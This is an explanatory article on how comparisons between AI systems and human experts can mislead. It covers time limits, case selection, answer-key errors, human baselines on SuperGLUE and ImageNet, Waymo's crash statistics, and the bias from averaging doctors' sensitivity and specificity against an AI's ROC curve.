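Identical conditions can handicap the AI too. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. That result helps explain why the AI was more persuasive, but an AI in a real campaign would not have those limits.

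An AI and its human comparison group may use different amounts of information even when both have the same options. MIRA, an AI agent that works within simulated patient records, diagnosed about 88% of cases correctly, compared with 78% for a panel of doctors. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes that MIRA ordered about twice as many blood tests as the doctors, which could itself explain its higher accuracy. A hospital would want to know whether the extra correct diagnoses were worth the extra tests.

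Normal conditions can make a comparison harder to interpret. Xing also points to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), in which doctors produced more practical and cost-effective care plans for real patients than AMIE did. The doctors' plans may have been better partly because of AMIE. Patients chatted with it before an appointment, and the doctor could read the transcript or a summary. Doctors had the chance to do so in 44 of the 60 cases they were surveyed about, and in 57% of those 44 they thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did.

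### Testing the effect of time

The most direct way to find out whether a deadline lowered human scores is to vary it at random. Suppose researchers have 12 pathologists, 120 slides and three time limits: one, five and 15 minutes per slide. Each pathologist reads every slide once, 40 under each limit, and the researchers rotate the slides so that four pathologists read each one under each limit. Differences in the pathologists' skill or the slides' difficulty then can't explain the effect of time, as they could in CAMELYON16. The pathologists should know the limit before they start a slide so that they can pace themselves, and should be free to finish early. Each would need up to 14 hours for the reading, spread over several days.

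The researchers can then plot the average score against the time allowed. If the AUC rises from 0.81 at one minute to 0.90 at five but only to 0.91 at 15, more time would probably add little, and an algorithm with an AUC of 0.95 is ahead for reasons other than the deadline. If the AUC is still rising steeply at 15 minutes, the researchers need a longer limit to measure what pathologists can do. An AI system's score may also depend on how long it runs, which is why RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, compares people and AI at several time budgets.

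An easier option is to set no limit and record how long people take. In *Assessment of deep learning assistance for the pathological diagnosis of gastric cancer*, 16 pathologists read 110 slides at their own pace while software timed each reading, excluding breaks. This design shows how well people perform at a pace they choose, but it doesn't show how extra time affects their accuracy. People spend longer on harder slides, so their slowest answers may well be their least accurate even if the extra time helped.

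When people use AI in a study, a tight deadline might make them rely on it more. That could make the AI look more useful than it would be at a normal pace, or more harmful if it is often wrong. In *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection*, six pathologists read 80 slides, half of them with AI assistance. The researchers gave them two to three days rather than a strict limit to avoid increasing their reliance on the AI.

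## Test cases and the answer key

The mix of cases in a test can determine whether the AI or the humans score higher, even if neither side's skill changes. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the radiologists missed most cases of the disease but were still more accurate overall than the AI, because only 2% of the patients had it. If half the patients had had the disease and both sides had kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the AI would have been right 93% of the time and the radiologists 66%. At those rates, the AI is more accurate whenever more than about 7.5% of the patients have the disease.

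Researchers add diseased cases, a practice known as enrichment, because at a rate of 2% they would otherwise need 5,000 patients to get 100 with the condition. But neither accuracy nor the share of alarms that are correct carries over from an enriched set to the clinic. In Cao's data, 70 of the AI's 268 alarms were correct, or 26%. On the half-diseased set, the figure would be 94%. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix in this way. However, people who expect a lot of disease may flag more cases than they would at work, while a program with a fixed threshold will not.

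Measured sensitivity also depends on how severe the diseased cases are. In CAMELYON16, the pathologists who had a time limit achieved a sensitivity of 93% for large deposits and 38% for small ones, so the organisers could have got almost any overall sensitivity between those figures by changing the proportion of large deposits.

### Questions chosen because people or models fail them

Developers of difficult tests often try questions on people and keep the ones those people get wrong, as GPQA did with non-experts. Suppose a test has 200 questions. People get 40% of the first hundred right and an AI gets 80%. On the second hundred, people get 80% and the AI gets 40%, so both average 60% overall. If the developers try each question on one person and keep those the person gets wrong, about 60 of the first hundred and 20 of the second will remain. On these 80 questions, a new group of people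 would average 50% and the AI 70%.

Choosing questions that models fail has the opposite effect. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) describe Dynabench, a project in which people write questions aimed at a particular model's weaknesses. Models scored far below people on its questions about images. The researchers warn that such tests can overemphasise rare cases.

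An AI may also have seen the answers in training. BART, an early language model, answered questions from the WebQuestions set without looking anything up. According to Declerck and colleagues, its accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. Forecasting tests based on past events and coding tasks with public solutions carry the same risk.

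### Radiologists with and without patient histories

Doctors usually know something about a patient before they look at a scan. A white patch on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. A test that shows doctors only the image takes this information away.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much a patient's history and an AI's predictions help radiologists read X-rays. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and used the records of 324 past Stanford patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also got the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), the AI's predictions, both,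 or neither. The AI, CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used only the image.

Every radiologist worked both with and without each kind of information. The largest group, 159 radiologists, saw different patients in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The other 35 read each case first without the AI's predictions and then with them.

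In the main analysis, the radiologists gave a probability that each of two broad types of abnormality was present. Five chest specialists with at least ten years' experience provided the answer key, using both the X-ray and the patient's history. An abnormality counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%.

Having the history reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the key by 4.0%, a statistically significant improvement. The AI's predictions made no significant difference on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did use the predictions, since their probabilities moved closer to the AI's. They did better when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and worse when it was unsure, and these effects cancelled out. The model that best fits the data suggests that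 the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same X-ray.

An image-only test would therefore have slightly underestimated these radiologists. Their average distance from the key was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a 4% improvement is about 0.01. Missing context could matter more elsewhere. For example, the study couldn't measure the effect of withholding earlier X-rays, because none of these patients had any. The key also put the AI at a disadvantage, because the specialists had seen histories that the AI had not.

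### How an answer key can favour AI

An answer key usually consists of human judgements, and some of them are wrong or arbitrary. Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs and 100 are labelled wrongly, such as a picture of a bride in front of a fence that is labelled "fence". People and an AI both get 95% of the other 900 right, which gives each of them 855 points. On the 100 mislabelled photographs, people give sensible answers and score nothing. The AI matches the key on 60 of them, because it trained on many photographs labelled in the same way and learned when labels tend to name the background. The AI scores 91.5% and people score 85.5%, even though their ability is the same.

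More generally, if a share *e* of the labels is wrong, then

measured gap = (1 − *e*) × gap on correctly labelled cases + *e* × difference in how often each side matches the wrong labels.

In the example, *e* is 0.1, the first gap is zero and the last difference is 0.6, which gives 0.06. If the wrong labels follow no pattern, neither side can predict them better, so the last term is zero. The errors then only shrink the gap, which favours whichever side is worse.

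Real labels do follow patterns. Some language tests require systems to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Declerck and colleagues cite research in which systems did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because the crowd workers who wrote contradictions had often just added a negative word. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that models sort into 1,000 categories, has a similar problem. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) found that in nearly a third of the photographs containing several objects, the label did not name the object that people thought was the main one, but models still predicted the label well.

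The clearest evidence comes from correcting the answer key. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found that about 12% of the labels in ImageNet's most widely used test set were wrong. Correcting them raised accuracy by up to 1.2% for models trained on labelled images, but by 5–6% for general-purpose models that handle both text and images. The first group had probably learned ImageNet's mistakes, while the general-purpose models, like people new to the test, had been marked wrong for reasonable answers.

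### Human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD

By 2023, the best language systems had exceeded the human scores on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, and on both versions of SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. Declerck and colleagues re-examined how the tests' developers had obtained those human scores.

On seven of the SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only some of the questions. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, they answered 100 of 3,245 and scored 89.0%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 94%, which includes the best system's 92.4%. Because the sample was random, its small size makes the human score uncertain but doesn't bias it. For most tasks, *SuperGLUE* (2019) used the majority vote of five briefly trained crowd workers, which probably raised the human score because a majority vote is usually more accurate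 than one worker's answers.

Errors in the key were a more serious problem. One question asked what changes the motion of a moving object, and the key accepted "Mass of the object" but rejected "The object's mass". In another task, people had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The researchers asked 25 people at a conference about six examples, and the majority disagreed with the key on three. The researchers had picked the examples to make a point, so the result is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

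For the first version of SQuAD, workers answered questions by highlighting part of a passage. The developers took one worker's answer as the human attempt and used other workers' answers as the key. Someone who highlighted "in May 1925" when the others had highlighted "May 1925" would not match exactly, while a system trained on many such answers could learn how much people usually highlight. The best system beat the human score by 8.3 points, but Declerck and colleagues think the method probably underestimated people.

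An earlier analysis of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, gives some idea of how much unclear questions matter. When the researchers kept only questions on which five people all agreed, the human lead grew by more than three points on average. Part of that growth is an artifact, because the filter also removes questions that people find hard. But on some tasks the systems scored lower on the clearer questions, which suggests that they had learned quirks of the answer key. Declerck and colleagues conclude that the tests showed neither that the systems were superhuman nor that people were still better. The systems they studied are now far out of date.

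### Human scores on ImageNet

ImageNet's original human score came from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives error rates of 5.1% and 12.0% for two trained annotators and uses the lower as its estimate of human error. Claims that models were superhuman followed in early 2015.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, wrote a new answer key and tested people again. Three of them reviewed 182,597 predictions that 72 models made on about 40,000 images, and they accepted every correct label for each image rather than just one. Five people then studied the categories for about two months and labelled 2,000 images. Half came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers collected by closely following the original method. The table shows the percentage correct.

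| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five people (lowest to highest) | 91.9–97.3 | 91.1–96.7 |
| Best model in 2020 | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| ResNet-50, an older model | 84.2 | 75.7 |

The best model beat two of the five people on the original images but none of them on the new ones, although the gap between it and the weakest person was within the margin of error. Each person's score changed by less than one point between the sets, while the models lost between five and eight. The original test had therefore overstated how well models would do on similar photographs. People made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dog breeds. On inanimate objects, the best person scored over 99% on both sets, while the best model scored 95% on the original set and 89% on the new one.

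The new key helped models as well as people, since accepting several labels raised the typical model's score by 8.9 points. The people tested were the paper's own authors, and after the test they reviewed new labels that had come from their own answers, which may have favoured them. Three had seen the test images while writing the key, though they then avoided them for six months. The person with the highest score on the original images was not one of those three.

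*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled the same 50,000 test images as Volkov and colleagues and found no valid label for 3,163 of them.

### When doctors decide who gets a confirming test

Using biopsy results as the answer key can favor doctors over an AI, because doctors mostly order biopsies for patients they already suspect are ill. Suppose 100 patients have cancer. The doctors suspect it in 80 and never biopsy the other 20, who are recorded as healthy. An AI flags 90 of the 100, including 72 that the doctors found and 18 that they missed. Its true sensitivity is 90%, compared with 80% for the doctors. But measured against the 80 recorded cancers, the doctors' sensitivity appears to be 100% and the AI's 90%, and the 18 cancers that only the AI found are counted as false alarms.

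Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by having the five specialists judge every patient. Many of the conditions they studied have no definitive test, and where one exists, whether a patient is tested depends on the radiologist's recommendation. But a panel can also favour doctors, because when radiologists write the answer key, an AI that detects a real sign of disease no radiologist can see is marked wrong. For diseases that eventually cause symptoms, researchers can instead follow every patient until symptoms reveal the missed cases, which may take years.

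### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

On public roads, researchers can't give people and AI the same cases, so they have to find human driving that resembles the AI's. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

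The human figure covers passenger vehicles in the same areas and leaves out freeways because the comparison is for surface streets. Waymo also weights the figure toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human rate differs greatly by location, at 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90% below that of local drivers, but only 66% below that of Phoenix drivers.

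Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while people often don't tell the police about theirs. The US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage to about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for more severe crashes, and it still has 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95% fewer that cause serious injury.

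The match is imperfect because crashes are more common late at night, and Waymo lacks the human mileage data it would need to adjust for time of day. The human drivers also include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That makes the comparison right for estimating the effect of replacing today's drivers, but not for claiming that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

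IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) dealt with unreported crashes differently. Researchers at the institute, a US road safety group, removed robotaxi incidents that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. This left 22% of the original 736 crashes, which involved several companies. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes over about 50 million miles. That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, and injury crashes were 81% lower. Deciding what a reasonable person would report takes judgement. But many people don't report crashes even when they should, so the result may understate Waymo's advantage.

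IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Gaps in the human records may explain part of this difference. Waymo (2025) stopped showing police-reported crashes on its website partly because California's data omit many crashes that damage only property. These gaps can't be the whole explanation, since the figure for Los Angeles, also in California, was 71%.

### Checking the cases and the key

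Readers need to know how the researchers chose the cases. Taking every patient who came to a clinic over some period preserves the real mix of disease and severity. If the researchers included a larger share of patients with the disease than clinics see, they should also calculate the results for the rate seen in practice. If they tried out the questions beforehand, they should say whose answers they used to decide which questions to keep.

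Outsiders can rarely inspect an AI's training data, so the safest test uses cases that didn't exist when training ended. Researchers can also collect a second set of test cases by the same method as the first, as with ImageNetV2, and see whether the AI's score falls while people's scores stay about the same.

Independent experts can check the key by re-examining a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's or the humans' answers. Re-examining only the AI's apparent mistakes would be unfair, because it could raise the AI's score but never lower it. If the experts find ten wrong labels in 200 cases, the error rate in the full set is probably between 3% and 9%, which is enough to create or hide a lead of two or three points.

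When experts disagree about the right answer, researchers can score the AI and the humans against several versions of the key. Agarwal and colleagues tried using the specialists' average probability instead of a yes or no, lowering the threshold from 50% to 30%, and leaving out ambiguous cases. With each version, patient histories still helped the radiologists, and the AI's predictions didn't help on average.

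## Averaging doctors' sensitivity and specificity

Studies that test an AI against several doctors often report one sensitivity and one specificity for "the average doctor". They plot this pair as a point, draw the AI's ROC curve, and conclude that the AI is better if the point lies below the curve. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, citing the review by Nagendran and colleagues, say that at least 70% of studies report such averages. The method puts doctors at a disadvantage whenever they differ in caution, and an AI can beat the group's average even when every doctor in the group is better than the AI.

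Doctors differ in caution. In 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) recount in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that this seemed mysterious until researchers found that some radiologists were readier than others to call an X-ray abnormal.

### Why the average falls inside the curve

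A ROC curve bends towards the top left of the plot because a sensible reader flags the most suspicious cases first. Most of those patients are diseased, so sensitivity rises quickly with few false alarms. A reader who flags more cases has to include less suspicious ones, and more of those patients are healthy, so sensitivity rises less with each extra false alarm. The curve therefore gets flatter from left to right, which makes it concave.

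The average of two points on a concave curve is the midpoint of the straight line between them, and the curve passes above that line. The same holds for any number of points. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves*, put this in symbols. Suppose *J* doctors all lie on one curve, *f*, which gives the sensitivity at each false positive rate, and their false positive rates are α₁ to α_J. Then

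[*f*(α₁) + … + *f*(α_J)] / *J* ≤ *f*([α₁ + … + α_J] / *J*).

The left side is the doctors' average sensitivity, and the right side is the sensitivity on their curve at their average false positive rate. The two are equal only if the doctors all have the same false positive rate or the curve is straight over the range of their rates. Otherwise they differ, however many doctors are recruited.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) point out in *Human Versus Machine* that averaging an AI's results at several thresholds would understate its performance in the same way. But researchers compare the doctors' average with the AI's whole curve, so only the doctors' performance is understated.

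### Two doctors and a slightly worse AI

The bell-curve model used earlier to estimate AUCs shows how large the effect can be. It treats the reader's impression of how suspicious a case is as a number. These numbers average 0 for healthy patients and *d* for diseased ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The reader flags every case above a threshold *c*, so

sensitivity = Φ(*d* − *c*) and false positive rate = Φ(−*c*),

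where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Skill is *d*, and caution is *c*.

Suppose two doctors both have *d* = 2, but one uses a threshold of 1.5 and the other 0.5. An AI is slightly less skilled, with *d* = 1.9. The last column gives the AI's sensitivity when its threshold is set to match that row's false positive rate.

| | False positive rate | Sensitivity | AI's sensitivity |
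|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious doctor | 6.7% | 69.1% | 65.5% |
| Less cautious doctor | 30.9% | 93.3% | 91.9% |
| "Average doctor" | 18.8% | 81.2% | 84.5% |

The AI is worse than each doctor but about three points better than their average. The curve through both doctors' results reaches a sensitivity of 86.7% at a false positive rate of 18.8%, so averaging understates their sensitivity by 5.5 points.

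In this model the AUC is Φ(*d*/√2), which gives 0.92 for the doctors and 0.91 for the AI. Someone who saw only the doctors' average sensitivity and specificity would infer a *d* of 1.77 and an AUC of 0.895. Any AI with a *d* between 1.77 and 2 would therefore appear to beat the average doctor, even though both doctors are more skilled.

The loss from averaging depends on how much the doctors differ in caution. They would lose only 1.5 points of sensitivity with thresholds of 1.25 and 0.75, but about 17 points with thresholds of 2 and 0.

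The average describes how the two doctors would perform if each patient saw one of them at random. They would catch 81.2% of disease cases and wrongly flag 18.8% of healthy patients. Replacing both with the AI would catch 84.5% of cases with no more false alarms. That gain would come from using one threshold for everyone, and the doctors would catch even more, 86.7%, if they agreed on a threshold themselves. So the average can support a claim about how replacing these doctors as they now work would affect patients, but not a claim that the AI is better at recognising disease.

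### Fitting a curve to a group of doctors

Medical statisticians have long faced this problem when combining studies of the same diagnostic test from different hospitals. Hospitals, like doctors, differ in how readily they call a result positive, so guidelines advise against averaging sensitivity and specificity separately. Statisticians instead fit a summary ROC curve to the studies. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer propose doing the same for reader studies, treating each doctor's results as a separate study.

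The method needs four counts for each doctor: diseased cases flagged, diseased cases missed, healthy cases flagged and healthy cases cleared. Standard software then fits a curve to all the doctors' results, assuming that doctors with higher sensitivity tend to have lower specificity. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend a "random-effects" version, which allows for extra sources of variation, such as doctors who are inconsistent or who read different cases. Researchers can then compare the area under the fitted curve with the AI's AUC.

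The result depends partly on the shape of curve the software assumes. The model Oakden-Rayner and Palmer used has the form

sensitivity = (false positive rate)^θ,

where a lower θ means a better reader and the AUC is 1/(1 + θ). Applied to the two doctors in the example, it gives the cautious one an AUC of 0.88 and the other 0.94, although the bell-curve model makes them equally skilled. A simple average of their θs gives an AUC of 0.91, close to the true 0.92. The fitted curve also extends beyond the doctors' points, so part of its area describes levels of caution at which no doctor in the study worked.

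In a blog post about the paper, Oakden-Rayner mentions two more limits of summary curves. Some simulation studies have found that they still underestimate performance. The method also understates how much the result depends on the choice of cases, because the doctors in a reader study usually all read the same ones.

### Re-analysing published studies

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted summary curves to CheXNet and four other well-known studies, reading most of the doctors' results off published graphs.

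The best-known example is a skin cancer study by Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*. In one test, 22 dermatologists looked at photographs of 33 melanomas and 97 harmless moles. For each, they chose either to biopsy or treat it, or to reassure the patient. The average of their results fell below the AI's curve, and a figure caption says the AI "outperforms the average of the dermatologists". (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer write that the study made no specific statement about the average dermatologist, but the caption does.) The abstract says only that the AI was "on par" with the experts.

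Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated a summary AUC of 0.97 for the dermatologists (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), against 0.94 for the AI. By their count, only four of the 22 dermatologists did worse than the supposed average.

This undermines the claim about the average dermatologist, but it doesn't show that the dermatologists were better than the AI. Esteva and colleagues also report that most individual dermatologists fell below the AI's curve, which averaging can't explain. The summary AUC can still be higher because it includes levels of caution at which few or no dermatologists worked. The study gives no interval for the AI's AUC, but with 33 melanomas and 97 moles, a standard formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.06, so the test was too small to establish whether the AI or the dermatologists were more skilled.

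Replacing the doctors' average with a summary curve changed little for a study of knee scans by Bien, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2018), *Deep-learning-assisted diagnosis for knee magnetic resonance imaging*. For detecting any abnormality, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer calculated a summary AUC of 0.953 for the doctors, compared with 0.937 for the AI, with overlapping intervals. The AI had also scored lower in the original comparison, where seven general radiologists averaged a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 84.4%, compared with the AI's 87.9% and 71.4%, though neither difference was statistically significant. On tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, the radiologists were significantly more sensitive, at 90.6% to the AI's 75.9%. Since averaging works against the doctors, an AI that trails their average in both sensitivity and specificity would be further behind a summary curve.

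*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020), the third study, reported that an AI surpassed radiologists at predicting breast cancer from mammograms. The radiologists' decisions came from their normal work, so each had read different patients' mammograms, and some had read many more than others. The point showing their average sensitivity and specificity fell below the whole 95% interval around the summary curve. Only a few radiologists, who had read a small share of the mammograms, did worse than this average. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer don't give a summary AUC for the radiologists, so their re-analysis doesn't show whether the AI would still have outperformed them. Another part of the study avoids the problem by comparing AUCs. The AI had a higher AUC than each of the six radiologists tested, and exceeded their average by 0.115.

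Tschandl and colleagues supplied the raw data for the largest group, 301 readers who each judged 28 images of skin lesions. The readers' experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten years. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted a separate curve for each level of experience, and the average for each level fell well below its curve. In CheXNet, by contrast, the radiologists' average was close to the summary curve.

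### Averaging accuracy or F1

Some studies average a single score for each doctor, such as accuracy or F1. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

Both scores depend on caution as well as skill, so averaging them can mislead even more than averaging sensitivity and specificity. The table compares the same two doctors and AI, assuming that 10% of patients have the disease. The AI now uses a threshold of 1.65, which gives it nearly its best possible F1.

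| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious doctor | 90.9% | 0.60 |
| Less cautious doctor | 71.6% | 0.40 |
| "Average doctor" | 81.2% | 0.50 |
| AI | 91.5% | 0.59 |

The AI's accuracy is ten points higher than the doctors' average, even though it is slightly less skilled than either doctor and misses 40% of cases. The doctor who flags more patients has low accuracy because of false alarms, but may still be making the right choice if missing the disease is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

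Developers can choose a threshold that suits the score they plan to report, while doctors usually follow the habits of their clinic. CheXNet's developers first reported average sensitivity and specificity and switched to average F1 in a later version, but this did not remove the problem.

### Comparing costs instead of curves

Merry and colleagues agree that averaging underestimates doctors, but they doubt that a human ROC curve is the right fix. Developers can set an AI to any threshold, whereas a doctor has one level of caution, shaped by experience with real patients. The curves they criticise join the outermost doctors' points with straight lines and extend to the corners of the plot. Where few doctors work, such as at very high sensitivity, these curves fall below what doctors could achieve. Merry and colleagues do not discuss fitted summary curves, which avoid the straight lines but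 must assume a shape.

They recommend asking who would do the least harm at a stated disease rate and a stated cost for each kind of error. If a share *p* of patients has the disease, the expected cost per patient is

*p* × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a missed case + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm.

A "dominance table" then lists which doctor or AI has the lowest cost over each range of assumptions. The table below covers the two doctors and the AI when 10% of patients have the disease. The doctors keep their usual thresholds, and the AI uses whichever threshold gives it the lowest cost.

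| How many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.8 | AI |
| 1.8 to 6.4 | Cautious doctor |
| 6.4 to 13 | AI |
| 13 to 44 | Less cautious doctor |
| More than 44 | AI |

The AI does better in three of the five ranges despite being less skilled, because only its threshold can change. If someone told the doctors that a missed case was ten times as bad as a false alarm, they might adjust, and with the best threshold they would beat the AI at every ratio. A summary curve is based on the assumption that doctors can adjust in this way, so a claim about skill should use it. A dominance table treats the doctors' threshold as fixed, which makes it more useful to a hospital choosing between an AI and its doctors as they now work.

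Merry and colleagues give an example with two AI models and 15 specialists looking for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. One of the models is best for screening, where 17.7% of people have the disease and a false alarm is as bad as a missed case. One of the specialists is best in the follow-up clinic, where the researchers assume that 41% have the disease and that a false alarm is five times as bad as a missed case.

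They acknowledge that their method doesn't yet allow for chance. This could favour the humans, because the best of 15 specialists on one set of cases is probably lucky as well as skilled.

### Private information and different priorities

Feng and colleagues look at why doctors' results might fall below an algorithm's curve even when the doctors know at least as much. A doctor may notice things that aren't in the algorithm's data, such as a patient's complexion. If doctors use this extra information correctly and share one threshold, their average lies above the algorithm's curve, but it can drop below the curve if their thresholds differ, as in the example of the two doctors.

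A single doctor may also use different thresholds for different patients. A doctor advising couples who hope to have a child might hesitate to call an older couple high-risk for fear of discouraging them. That doctor's results can then fall below the algorithm's curve even if they aren't averaged with other doctors' results.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with free pre-pregnancy check-ups in Henan, China, where 1,526 doctors had rated the risk for 192,551 couples. The doctors' average fell well below the curve of a neural network that predicted abnormal pregnancy outcomes, though some individual doctors were above it. The researchers excluded the doctors who did worse than the network and split the remaining patients by whether an earlier pregnancy had gone badly. The doctors were slightly above the network's curve within each group, but below it when the groups were combined. This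 shows that varying thresholds can reverse the result in real data, but not that doctors in general matched the network, since the researchers had kept only the better doctors.

*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, a later paper by Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), compared each doctor separately with an algorithm, using check-ups from across China. It counted the algorithm as better only if one of the algorithm's settings had at least a 95% probability of beating the doctor on both sensitivity and false positive rate. The algorithm passed this test against 46.1% of doctors. Replacing those doctors' decisions with the algorithm's on separate data raised overall sensitivity by 46.6% and lowered the false positive rate by 10.1%. Averaging therefore does not explain the algorithm's advantage over many doctors.

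The other 53.9% of doctors may still have been worse than the algorithm. The median doctor had made about 400 diagnoses. If 2.2% of pregnancies had an abnormal outcome, as in the Henan data, only about nine of those 400 did, which is too few to measure a doctor's sensitivity precisely. The test also assumes that each doctor uses the same threshold for every patient, which the team's earlier results had called into question.

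### What studies should report

The simplest improvement is to compare the AI with each doctor at that doctor's own false positive rate and then average the differences. In the example, the AI's sensitivity is 3.6 percentage points lower than the cautious doctor's and 1.4 lower than the other's. The average correctly puts the AI 2.5 percentage points behind, whereas comparing it with the average doctor puts it about three ahead. Merry and colleagues consider this kind of matching the most informative of the existing methods they reviewed, but object that researchers usually pick just one or two operating points to match. Researchers who use every doctor's operating point don't have to make that choice.

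Studies should also plot every doctor and publish each one's true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so that others can fit a summary curve or weigh missed cases against false alarms without reading points off a graph. Two or three doctors are too few for a reliable summary curve, so their individual results are more informative.

Another option is to have doctors rate their confidence on a scale. Treating each rating in turn as the threshold gives every doctor a separate ROC curve, and researchers can average the AUCs. This suits mammography, where radiologists already score images, but doctors in other fields often don't rate their confidence at work. Oakden-Rayner cites research showing that doctors' ratings cluster at the two ends of the scale, and a review of 51 studies that all used confidence ratings, 31 of them for tasks where clinicians don't normally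 give any. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) avoids averaging by using one radiologist's ratings of mammograms, but one radiologist is weak evidence about radiologists in general. Even for this one reader, the AUC depended on how the researchers drew the curve. It was 0.934 when they joined the measured points and 0.921 when they fitted a smooth curve.

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) compared each of two readers with three products that detect bleeding in the skull. Both readers were significantly more sensitive than two of the products, but only one reader was significantly more sensitive than the third. Averaging the two readers' sensitivities would have hidden this difference.

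Some studies still compare AI with the average reader. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) tested three radiologists on X-rays of children with a suspected bowel obstruction and found that their overall specificity was significantly lower than the AI's (77.1% versus 81.7%). But two of the three had higher specificities than the AI (87.2% and 89%), and the third's 55% lowered the average. The AI's lead in sensitivity was much larger (81.7% versus 49.7%), so averaging probably doesn't explain the overall result.

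*Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs* (2025) compared an AI with the average of four readers on 118 dental X-rays. The AI was 67.9 points more sensitive to signs of disease around the tips of tooth roots, without a meaningful loss of specificity. Differences in caution are unlikely to produce a gap that large. For missing teeth, its lead was only 4.7 points, small enough that seeing the four readers' results separately could change the conclusion.

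Reviews can repeat the mistake when they combine studies. *Artificial intelligence versus radiologists in predicting lung cancer treatment response* (2025) pools sensitivity and specificity separately and finds AI ahead by six points in sensitivity and four in specificity. This pooling lowers the figures for both AI and radiologists, and more for whichever group's caution varies more from study to study. Without a summary curve for each group, readers can't tell how much of AI's lead comes from the pooling.

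Averaging can also mislead in studies of AI assistance. If the AI only brings doctors' thresholds closer together, their average sensitivity and specificity can both rise even though none of them has become better at recognising disease. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) reports pooled figures and each reader's AUC with and without the AI. The AUC rose for all six readers, significantly for three. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026) plots a curve for every reader alongside the average.

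## Averages, panels, repeated attempts and uncertainty

The human score in a comparison can come from one person, the average of several people, the best of them, or a panel that votes. The AI's score can come from one attempt, an average over many, or the best of many. If the two scores are calculated differently, a gap can appear even when the abilities are equal. CAMELYON16, for example, compared the best of 32 algorithms with the average of 11 pathologists working under a time limit. Such a mismatch often changes which side wins, but it didn't in this case, because the best algorithm also beat the best of those pathologists.

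### One reader against a panel

Suppose five doctors each read 80% of X-rays correctly, and their mistakes are independent, so one doctor's mistake on an X-ray doesn't make another's more likely. A panel that follows the majority is right whenever at least three of the five are right. The chance of that is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94.

An AI that is right 88% of the time is eight points more accurate than the average doctor but six points less accurate than the panel. Even a panel of three would be slightly more accurate than the AI, at 89.6%.

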